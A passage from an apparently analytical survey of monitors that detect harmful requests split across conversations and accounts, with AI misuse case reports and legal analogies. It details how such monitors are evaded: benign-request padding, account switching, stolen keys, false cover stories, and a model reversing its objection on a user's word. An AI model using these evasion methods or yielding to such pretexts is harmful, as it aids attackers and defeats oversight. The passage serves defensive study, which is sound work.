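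Brown and colleagues then tested whether detectors could tell pieces of the refused questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which frontier models almost never refuse. The guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on these pieces, only a little better than guessing, compared with 0.71 on conventional jailbreaks. After training on a fifth of the examples, it reached 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. The 0.76 may be too high, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the harmful questions but not the harmless ones, and the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style.

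The next step was to judge users instead of requests. Brown and colleagues' monitor scores every request, stores each user's 30 most suspicious ones and gives them to a language model, which decides whether to block the user. Storing the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent keeps harmless ones from pushing earlier evidence out of view. The stored requests supply evidence that was missing, but the improvement depended on the model reading them. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained guard model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model.

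The method works only if harmful pieces usually score higher than the same user's harmless requests. An AUC of 0.76 means that a harmful piece scores lower in about a quarter of comparisons. Suppose an attacker sends ten harmful pieces, and both kinds of score follow normal curves of equal width. If he also sends 20 harmless requests, all 30 fit in the record. If he sends 390 harmless requests, the highest-scoring ones fill most of the record, and only about three of the ten harmful pieces remain. With 3,990, the record contains less than one harmful piece on average and looks much like that of an innocent user who writes a lot.

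In the trials, harmless requests increased false alarms for every detector. When the monitor's recall was 90 per cent, only 13 to 19 per cent of the users it flagged were attackers. That share hardly changed as harmful requests fell from one in ten to one in 4,000, but this may not show that the monitor is robust. The simulated users had at most 400 past requests, so at one in 4,000 at least nine in ten attackers would have had no harmful request in their history. If the same limit applied to this comparison, the monitor would have had to flag nearly everyone to reach 90 per cent recall.

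Isak and Dressman store an inventory for each user instead of a list of messages. Experts first write down the components that each kind of attack requires. For each conversation $j$, a language model reads only the assistant's output and fills in a vector $v_j$, with a 1 for every component that the assistant produced and a 0 for the others. After $m$ conversations, the user's inventory is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_m,$$

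which has a 1 wherever any conversation did. Repeated and harmless conversations add nothing. The monitor flags a user whose inventory contains a large enough share of the components of any one attack.

In a test of 336 cases, the inventory caught 75 per cent of attacks, compared with 44.6 per cent for a model that judged each conversation separately. A record of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72 per cent, too close to the inventory's result to show which is better. Adding harmless conversations made little difference to any of the three. When the attacker repeated suspicious messages 25 times, the share of attacks caught fell from 59 to 43 per cent for the record and from 73 to 66 per cent for the inventory. With fewer repeats, the record had caught more than 59 per cent.

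Because the inventory never drops old entries, the method could wrongly flag long-standing customers. A web developer might ask for a login form in March, an email template in June and hosting instructions in October. Together these are components of a phishing site, a fake page that collects passwords. The harmless test cases came largely from public chat logs, so they probably included few people with such long histories. The method also can't detect an attack whose components no expert has listed.

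### Clusters across accounts

An attacker can escape both kinds of record by sending each piece of a harmful request from a new account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares requests from all accounts as they arrive.

The researchers first needed attacks that an ordinary monitor would miss. They simulated a coordinating model that knew the whole goal of a hard cybersecurity exercise and passed subtasks to GPT-5.2 agents, each of which saw only its own subtask. A monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini caught nearly all attacks that divided the task within one conversation, but only about 20 per cent of those that divided it among agents. The coordinating model solved none of the exercises alone and 37 to 40 per cent with the agents' help. A stronger coordinator, GLM-5, solved 90 per cent alone and gained little or nothing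 from the agents, so uplift again shrank as the attacker's own model improved.

The defence begins with an ordinary monitor, which scores each request from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks in its own conversation. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares this embedding, $e_t$, with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster and chooses the most similar:

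$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, \langle e_t, c_j \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for a measure of similarity. If even the best match is poor, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one, and the centre of that cluster shifts slightly. Comparing a request with cluster centres is much quicker than comparing it with every past conversation. If a million conversations form 10,000 clusters, it takes a hundredth as many comparisons.

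The system keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster, without duplicates, and adds up the highest scores. Suppose a company refuses a single request only if it scores above 0.9, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores total 2.5. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would pass individually but together trigger a review. A fairly high score for the current request can also trigger one. A language model then reads the suspicious entries from different conversations side by side and decides whether to refuse the current request. The model is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

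Brown and colleagues mixed attacks on 50 tasks into records of harmless work by coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless conversations refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
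| 100 | One conversation | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | One conversation | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0 | 4.30 |

Reading across accounts was better at every setting in the table, but at a false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent it caught only five or six more of the 50 attacks. That rate is also high for a real service. In one simulated stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the harmless ones. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, and real misuse is probably much rarer than the one conversation in a hundred simulated here.

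The monitor that read across accounts also caught attacks earlier than the ordinary one. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the measure of time to detection fell by about 30 per cent, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks, because the measure counts a missed attack as running to its end. The monitor that read across accounts caught 85 per cent of attacks, and the ordinary one caught 68.3 per cent.

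About 99 per cent of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor. The rest have to wait while the second model reads the related conversations.

Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found that the pieces of one attack could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, and that ambiguous old entries could stay in a cluster and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues then had the monitor check several related clusters and rank the stored entries by suspicion.

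The monitor caught 82 per cent of 644 sessions in which red-teamers planted text to deceive the model that reads across accounts. It also caught all 29 sessions that divided a task within one conversation. To the researchers' surprise, it was useful against conventional jailbreaks too, because people refining a jailbreak tried variants of it from different accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related material built up in other sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. That effect may be weaker in practice, since six attackers among millions of customers would leave far fewer similar attempts than six people working on a small set of exercises.

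Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task. Clustering also works only when the pieces resemble each other, as subtasks of a cybersecurity exercise often do. Questions about a holiday, a dog and a spare key are too different to be grouped this way.

### Detection without user identities

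Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, address both problems. They assume the company has no reliable information about who sent a request, and they train a model to recognise that dissimilar requests can serve the same plan.

Their system makes two embeddings of every request. One represents its ordinary meaning. The other comes from a model that the researchers trained on pieces of about 6,900 harmful plans and tested on plans it had not seen. If $z_i$ is the embedding of one harmful piece and $P(i)$ is the set of other texts from the same plan, training tries to reduce

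$$\log\Big(\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}\Big) \;-\; \frac{1}{\tau}\,\underset{p \in P(i)}{\text{average}}\,(z_i \cdot z_p),$$

where each product of two embeddings measures how similar they are, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the training reacts to differences in similarity. The sum covers all other requests in the training batch, including harmless ones, while the average covers only the rest of the same plan. The result is small when a piece lies close to the rest of its plan and far from everything else. Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes them away from harmful pieces without forcing them into clusters of their own.

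When a new request arrives, TwinGate first checks whether it means almost the same as an earlier one, and if so repeats the earlier decision. This keeps the system from blocking a popular harmless question every time someone asks it. If there is no such match, the system blocks the request if its second embedding is close enough to that of any past request from any user.

TwinGate interrupted more than 76 per cent of harmful plans while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. On average, the first interruption came at about the third piece of a plan, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring three earlier matches instead of one lowered recall from 77 to 51 per cent. In a simulation with an automated attacker, TwinGate reduced the attacker's success rate from about 99 to 9 per cent. The rate rose to only 18 per cent when the attacker knew the details of the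 trained model.

These figures do not show that TwinGate is more accurate than the online clusters, because its false-positive rate counts requests and the 1.47 per cent counts conversations. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent gives someone who sends 50 harmless requests a 9.5 per cent chance of having at least one blocked. Also, language models wrote all the pieces, although the results were nearly as good for pieces by a model that had contributed nothing to the training data.

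Because all users share one history, one user's question can cause the system to refuse another's. A shared privacy budget has the same drawback. A more serious weakness is that most of the harmless requests in the test were unrelated to dangerous subjects, so the system rarely had to distinguish an attacker from a student who wanted the same information.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, whose lead author also led the work on TwinGate, adds that comparison. It tests ten detectors on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that the attacks need. The detectors include adapted versions of TwinGate and of the clustering across accounts that Brown and colleagues developed. Each detector was allowed to refuse at most 1 per cent of the matching harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop the attacks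 or exceeded those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the detectors, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. TwinGate's good results therefore seem to depend on harmless users and attackers asking for different things.

### Clustering after the fact

A company that doesn't need an immediate decision can cluster conversations later. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, also called Clio. A language model summarises each conversation, the system groups summaries with similar embeddings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio normally discards small groups and hides who took part. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off some of these protections, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts.

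In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Clio could detect the accounts because they kept making nearly the same request. The pieces of a divided task, however, differ from each other, so a system that groups conversations by topic would probably put the stranger's question about the dog with other questions about dogs.

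Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to finding rare misuse, even when a single case could be very serious. Anthropic doesn't automatically penalise accounts based on a cluster. The delay gives people time to check for innocent explanations, since a cluster can include users who did nothing wrong. But attackers keep any answers they have already received.

### What each method needs

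| Method | Links requests by | Stores | Needs similar pieces? | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of suspicious requests | Account | Up to 30 requests per user | No | Before the next answer |
| Magnet | Account | A list of components per user | No, but experts must list them | After a conversation |
| Online clusters | Content | Cluster centres and suspicious conversations | Yes | Before the answer |
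| TwinGate | Content | Two embeddings and a decision per request | Only as its trained model measures similarity | Before the answer |
| Clio | Content | Conversations, summaries and groups | Yes | Afterwards |

Methods that rely on accounts can combine dissimilar requests if they all come from one account. Brown and colleagues point out that changing accounts takes money and effort, especially if the company verifies identities or payment details, and that frequent changes may look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method or device. A company could run several of the methods together, using account records to catch attackers who keep one account and clusters to catch those who switch but send similar requests. Neither would catch someone who sends dissimilar requests from accounts with no visible connection.

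Storage limits all of these detectors. TwinGate can search six million past requests on one graphics processor, but a large service would receive that many quickly. It kept most of its accuracy when merging similar entries cut the number stored to a quarter, but a patient attacker can wait until the company deletes or merges the earlier evidence. Keeping that evidence longer increases the privacy risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information even from Clio's summaries. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* proposes another search for requests that share a goal, but recommends it only for monitoring and for selecting cases to review, partly because it would require a searchable store of sensitive conversations.

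### What a single provider cannot see

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that a monitor working only from the company's own traffic can't tell one attacker with several accounts from several unrelated users if the messages are the same. For example, three new accounts might ask a chatbot about the holidays, the dog and the spare key at number 12. They may belong to one burglar or to three neighbours who never speak to each other, and the monitor has to treat both cases the same way. Studying the chatbot's draft answers or internal activity doesn't help, because the chatbot computes them from the same messages.

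The proof also gives the price of protection. For a single task and an attacker who doesn't try again after a refusal, the lowest success rate that any defence can guarantee is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the number of harmless requests for the necessary piece that the fewest other people want, and $B$ is the average number of those requests that the company refuses. Suppose five house-sitters also ask where the spare key is, and more people ask about the dog and the holidays. To be sure of stopping the burglar, the company has to refuse all five house-sitters. If it refuses half the time, the burglar succeeds half the time, and his chances improve if he can retry.

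This result assumes that the company can't tell house-sitters from burglars by their accounts. If the house-sitters write from accounts the company has known for years, it can answer the question only for those accounts and stop most attackers while refusing few house-sitters. New customers would be refused until they had established a history.

Identity checks don't help when an attacker divides the work between companies. Each company might verify his identity perfectly and still see only one harmless question. Isak and Dressman expect such attacks to be stronger than the ones they tested, because the attacker could give each piece to the model least likely to refuse it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio may miss misuse spread over different models. Companies could compare records, but they would need a common way to identify customers or would have to search each other's conversations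 for related content.

Even if companies cooperated completely, they would not see what the attacker does on his own computer. In Brown and colleagues' benchmark, the weak model that divides the question and assembles the answer runs locally, so neither the complete harmful question nor the finished answer ever reaches GPT-5. This local work contains the clearest evidence of the attacker's purpose. A provider can withhold only the pieces it supplies, and that stops him only if he can't get them elsewhere.

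## Reports of misuse and safety tests of systems in use

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers who kept their overall plan in their own software and sent Claude only pieces of it, much as the simulated attackers did. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

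### A campaign divided among agents

The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

The hackers also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. This lie may have mattered as much as splitting the attack into steps. Copying password records out of a company's database is routine for a firm hired to test the company's security, but a guard model would probably flag it without that cover story. Most of the steps in DecompBench, by contrast, passed guard models without a cover story.

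Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say which signal that was, or whether its systems had connected the sessions by then. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. A stateful monitor could detect that rate without analyzing any of the tasks. But the rate shows only that software is sending the requests, and honest security firms automate their tests too.

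Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and warning the organisations affected. This is good evidence that a company can reconstruct an attack it already knows about, but weaker evidence that linking sessions would have revealed the attack, because investigators with one confirmed account know what to look for in the others. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection and on ways to investigate attacks spread over many accounts.

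Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it added to the group's capabilities. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, which a state can hire people to run. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

### Accounts with a common purpose

OpenAI's threat report of February 2025 describes the fraudulent job applicants whom Brown and colleagues later used as an example. The company banned accounts used to write CVs, cover letters and interview answers for invented people. After some applicants got jobs, the users asked for help with the work itself and for excuses to avoid video calls. OpenAI noted that the pattern matched a scheme that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea. Any one of the letters could have come from an honest applicant, but an honest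 applicant would not need letters describing several people's careers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of Russian accounts. The accounts promoted a supposed expert community in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. A post recommending a think tank is harmless by itself. The deception was about who was behind it, and much of the evidence was on the website rather than in the chats. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

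Investigators can also connect people who use different methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. Each cluster had its own tools and routines, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. A system that matches requests by content might have missed the connection.

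The same report describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and the group saved its instructions, target lists and stolen login details so that each session could resume where the last one ended. Supplying these records to a new session can help the agent work faster, but it also exposes much of the plan to any monitor that reads the session. An attacker who starts every session afresh, as in DecompBench, reveals little of the plan to the agent, but the agent then lacks everything useful from earlier sessions.

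Stolen accounts are harder to deal with. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month. He accessed it only with stolen API keys, which let a customer's software use Claude. His software switched between keys, so his requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. He took about 140,000 records from one platform, including people's political opinions.

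Detectors that keep a record for each user rely on each account belonging to one person. Here an innocent company and an attacker shared an account. A record of the most suspicious requests might still contain the attacker's, but banning the account would cut off the victim, and an identity check would confirm the victim's identity instead of the attacker's. The attacker also switched between several customers' keys, which divided the evidence among their accounts. The AI provider would need signs that someone else was using a key, such as a sudden change in where the requests came from or what they were for.

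The user's identity is sometimes a large part of the evidence of misuse. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, reports that Anthropic described five cases in which banned accounts had used Claude for research into highly contagious diseases. In each case, Anthropic suspected the users of ties to a government or military in a country where it doesn't allow use of Claude, or the users had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both. Vaccine laboratories also study contagious diseases, so the subject alone would not have shown what these users intended. But a hidden location is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because an ordinary biologist in one of those countries would also have to hide their location to use Claude.

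### False statements of purpose

Company reports describe the users that a company caught. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, instead used prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on hackers' own computers. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (August 2026).

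Talos found that most of the time a user simply claimed to be allowed to do something, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated tricks. Claims to own the equipment were among the most common, and in many cases the model complied without proof. Some users said they were taking part in a security contest or looking for flaws that companies pay people to report. Others split risky work across sessions and files, which Talos also judged effective.

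Mai and colleagues found that giving an innocent purpose made answers about fraud only somewhat more useful. Programming agents may be easier to deceive because much security work is legal only with permission. A server's owner and an intruder can need the same test, and the model can't verify who owns the server.

In one set of logs, a man wanted to send messages to millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up to his site and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He replied that they were former users of the site. The model then reversed its judgement and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". The lists bore the names of other businesses, and the model suggested an innocent reason for this that the man had not offered.

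This is accommodation in Lewis's sense, except that the model had already objected to the missing premise and then accepted it on the man's word. The model also had evidence against him, because it could see the names of the lists, and elsewhere in the logs he described them as separate audiences, one of them 20 million shoppers from another company. Using that evidence better might have prevented the mistake, but a model given only a user's claim to own a server could not tell from the claim that it was false.

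Another user said he was testing his home network's protection against floods of traffic. The model had already built him the basic tool when he mentioned Android televisions, of which he seemed to control nearly 2,000. The model then began to resist, and it kept resisting when he said the devices were his own virtual machines.

Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection. That seems right for the people in its logs, but the collection probably contains too many successes, because someone whom a model refused at once would leave a short log and no malicious program for researchers to find. Refusals may also achieve little when users can switch to another model. After a model refused one user's task, the user took it to a model without safeguards, which completed it.

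### Questions asked before an attack

On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. A week later, the Associated Press reported that police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The police found the questions while investigating the explosion, and nobody is known to have noticed them beforehand.

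The harm came from combining the requests, but even a monitor that saw all three questions would have had little evidence of harmful intent. Explosive targets are legal for shooting practice in the United States, so a sport shooter planning a holiday weekend could ask about all three subjects. That would innocently explain the whole set, just as the chemistry course explained all ten requests in the earlier example.

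Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a chatbot about these three things and one of them is planning an attack. A monitor that flagged the combination would be right once in 10,000 flags. If the company reported every case to the police, it would make 2,500 reports a quarter about this combination alone. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement for all reasons in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises a post by the company.

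OpenAI therefore probably could not have distinguished the questions from ordinary curiosity with enough confidence to justify a report or a ban. A request that sport shooting did not explain, such as one about a crowded building, would have changed that. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to draw a line when a conversation starts to move towards threats. None of the reported subjects of the questions amounts to a threat. The soldier wrote his grievances in notes on his phone, which OpenAI could not read.

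The difficulty of detecting such requests is easy to overlook in hindsight. After an explosion, investigators can search one man's history and find three relevant questions, but a monitor has to pick those questions out from everyone else's without knowing that an explosion will follow.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, before killing herself, according to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had detected the suspect's account in June 2025 while scanning for misuse, including the furthering of violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

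The evidence in this case was strong enough for a ban, so a better detector would not have solved the problem. OpenAI had to decide which of the accounts it banned were dangerous enough to report. Judging that decision fairly would require knowing how many other people OpenAI banned for similar conversations and how many of them later hurt anyone. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI promised to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically and to prioritize finding the most dangerous offenders.

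OpenAI announced further changes in October. Bot Mutiny reports that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. The three Las Vegas subjects would not obviously count as such signs. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Attackers therefore won't get more detail by lying about their reason, but historians who give a true reason will also get less.

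### Covert tests by the US government

Outside testers know which requests are harmful because they sent them. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in the spring, two of the chatbots gave investigators information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information for attacking the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible, and it did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

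In every test, the safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got around them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". These may or may not include splitting up a request or giving a false purpose, so the results are better evidence about safeguards in general than about either method.

The reactions suggest that recognising harm was only part of the difficulty, because a system detected something wrong each time and the investigators could still carry on. A stateful monitor that recorded the first refusal could judge the next requests more strictly. After a suspension, it would also have to recognise the same person in a new account.

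According to GAO, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots combined it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Glukhov and colleagues argued that someone who splits a task must supply the structure that joins the pieces, but here the chatbots supplied much of it. This makes the plan more useful to an attacker, but also easier for an exchange classifier to detect, because the assembled plan appears in the model's answers. To measure uplift, a second team would have to try to produce the same plans with only a library and a search engine.

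Four tests are too few to estimate how often such attempts work. Even if attempts worked only half the time, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. Investigators with expert advice and no fear of arrest may also persist longer than most criminals, though a few criminals are more skilled than the investigators.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

| Case | Who noticed, and when | Main evidence | Where the harm lay |
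|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code | Anthropic, during the campaign | Sustained activity | Assembled, with a false purpose |
| Invented job applicants | OpenAI, after applications had begun | Match with a known scheme | Assembled, with false identities |
| Russian influence campaign | OpenAI, while it was running | Posts, then a website | Assembled, with a hidden origin |
| Research on contagious diseases | Anthropic, during use | Suspected ties or hidden identity | Possible harm, with a hidden identity |
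| Mass emailing | Talos, from logs found later | The user's own prompts | False purpose |
| Traffic-flooding tool | The model, after building it | Later messages | False purpose |
| Las Vegas explosion | Police, afterwards | ChatGPT history | Assembled |

None of these cases depends on implied harm alone, probably because the teams that collect them are looking for adversaries such as hackers and propagandists. They would probably miss a case in which a chatbot overlooks a user's hint of suicide, because no adversary is involved. The rarity of implied harm in these reports is therefore not evidence that it is rare in general.

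Assembled harm is also likely to be underreported, since its purpose is often to avoid detection. Let $s$ be the share of misuse that is split into harmless pieces, $d_s$ the chance that the company detects split misuse, and $d_o$ the chance that it detects open misuse. The share of split cases among those it detects is

$$\frac{s\,d_s}{s\,d_s + (1-s)\,d_o}.$$

If half of all misuse is split, and the company detects 10 per cent of split cases but 80 per cent of open ones, only 11 per cent of the cases it knows about will be split. Better detection of split tasks would raise this figure even if nobody's behaviour changed.

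A company then chooses which of its cases to publish, which can create the opposite bias. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Elaborate campaigns run by many agents may therefore make up a far larger share of the report than of actual misuse.

A lack of reported cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models among those in the report, an attempt to copy a model by collecting its answers. The models' stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have got past them unnoticed.

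Totals without a denominator don't help much either. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. An increase next quarter could mean a larger number of dangerous users, a better detector or a lower threshold for referring users to the police.

All the companies could benefit from how readers interpret these reports. An AI company can show that it is vigilant, and it can also show that its model is capable if the model carried out most of the attack. Cisco sells security products. Details that embarrass the publisher are more credible, and Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign has several: some intrusions succeeded, a simple lie deceived Claude, and Claude made up results. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work needs more caution, because only Anthropic has the records behind it.

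Talos's logs could help to estimate how much misuse goes undetected, which can't be done from company reports. Talos found the users in these logs without relying on the companies' detectors. If the companies could match the logs to accounts, they could count how many they had banned before Talos told them. If they had banned 20 of 50, they would have detected about 40 per cent of such users. The figure for all attackers would probably be lower, because people who leave their logs exposed online are likely to be careless about hiding from the company too.

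## How courts and regulators judge the combination of harmless parts

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a set of harmless-looking requests justifies a ban. Courts and regulators have long made similar decisions about newspaper articles, cash deposits and government files. They usually have to state the test they apply, and the people affected can dispute the result.

### True statements with a false implication

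In June 1971 the Memphis Press-Scimitar reported that a woman had shot Ruth Nichols in the arm. According to the article, the suspect had gone to the Nichols home and "found her husband there with Mrs. Nichols". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libel by Implication* (2026) notes that many readers apparently took this to mean the suspect had caught the two in an affair. Mrs Nichols changed her telephone number four times because of harassing calls. Mrs Nichols's own husband and two neighbours had been in the living room too, talking with them.

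The newspaper replied that every material fact in the article was true. Justice Brock (1978), writing for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols*, rejected this defence. He asked whether the article would affect a reader differently from the full truth. A complete account could not have suggested an affair, so the truth of the separate statements was not a defence.

Grice's maxim of Quantity explains the readers' mistake, since they would expect a reporter to mention that the husband was at home. The omission created the implication, and one more sentence would have removed it. A guard model given only the article couldn't detect the problem, because the article left out who else was in the house. A chatbot could detect it if a user supplied a fuller draft and asked it to cut the references to the husband and the neighbours.

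Brock also held that a private person need only prove negligence, meaning that the newspaper took too little care to check whether the story was true and whether it was defamatory. A publisher can therefore be liable for an implication it never intended. In this case, the police had written two reports on the shooting, only one of which listed the other people in the house, and the parties disputed whether the reporter could have seen both.

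Judge Hall (1993) applied a stricter test in the federal appeals case *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder, Incorporated*. Roger Chapin's charity sold $15 parcels of snacks for American soldiers in the Gulf. A newspaper described "hefty mark-ups", asked whether the soldiers or Chapin would benefit more, and said it was unclear where the rest of the money went. Chapin complained that this implied he was pocketing it.

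Hall ruled that when the stated facts are true, the words must also "affirmatively suggest that the author intends or endorses the inference". The article did not do this, because the reporter did not know where the money went and Chapin had declined to tell him. The hardest passage was a congressman's remark that nobody should line their pockets by exploiting the holidays. Hall thought it newsworthy that a congressman had made this charge, even if the charge was defamatory.

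Hall accepted that a question can be defamatory if a reader would reasonably take it to assert a false fact. The lobby notice asking when the new neighbours will stop stealing parcels would probably meet that test, because it presupposes that they have been stealing them, whereas asking where a charity's money goes presupposes only that the charity has money.

The two decisions differ partly because Chapin was a public figure and the article concerned a public matter, and the US Constitution protects the press most strongly in such cases. Even so, Judge Widener, one of the three judges in *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder, Inc.*, dissented.

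A test based on endorsement is easy to escape if the court looks only at the words, because a speaker can choose ones that seem harmless out of context, as the man who admires the shop does. In Pendleton v. Newsome, a 2015 decision quoted in Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Defamation By Implication Is an Intentional Tort*, the court required proof that the speaker intended the implication, but allowed the evidence to come from the circumstances. It reasoned that people could otherwise defame others freely by choosing such words.

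Judges do not always agree about context. In a later case from the Tennessee courts, an advertisement mentioned that a company had received a million dollars from the state. The majority found that the advertisement contained no other statement about the company. A dissenting judge, citing the Nichols case, argued that the majority should have considered what the advertisement could convey to a reasonable person.

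### Cash deposits below the limit

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 paid in or taken out in one business day. For example, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, counts deposits of $5,000 and $6,000 by the same person on the same day as $11,000.

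The rule requires no judgement about motives, and an honest customer who exceeds the total loses little, because the bank only files a report. But the rule applies only if the bank knows about the transactions. FinCEN considered a customer who sent money through two agents of one firm on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the firm knew about both, and the rule depends on what the institution knows. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by using another branch.

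An AI provider would find the total harder to calculate, because answers have no common unit. Two answers about a house may help a burglar more than twenty others. Isak and Dressman's inventory of attack components comes closest to providing a unit, but someone still has to set the limit on how many components are allowed.

A customer can also stay below a daily total by spreading deposits over several days or banks. Congress therefore made it an offence in 1986 to "structure" transactions for the purpose of avoiding a report, even if the money is legal. The U.S. Code, in *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

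### What must the offender know?

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), considered whether that purpose was enough for a conviction. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack and brought $100,000 of it in cash. Staff told him they had to report cash above $10,000 but not a cashier's cheque. They lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. After learning that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks.

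Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but argued that he had not known this was illegal. Five of the nine judges agreed that the government had to prove he knew. Congress had set criminal penalties only for people who broke the rule "willfully", and the majority thought this word had to require something more than intending to avoid the reports. Lower courts had also interpreted the word in related provisions to mean that a person must know they are breaking the law.

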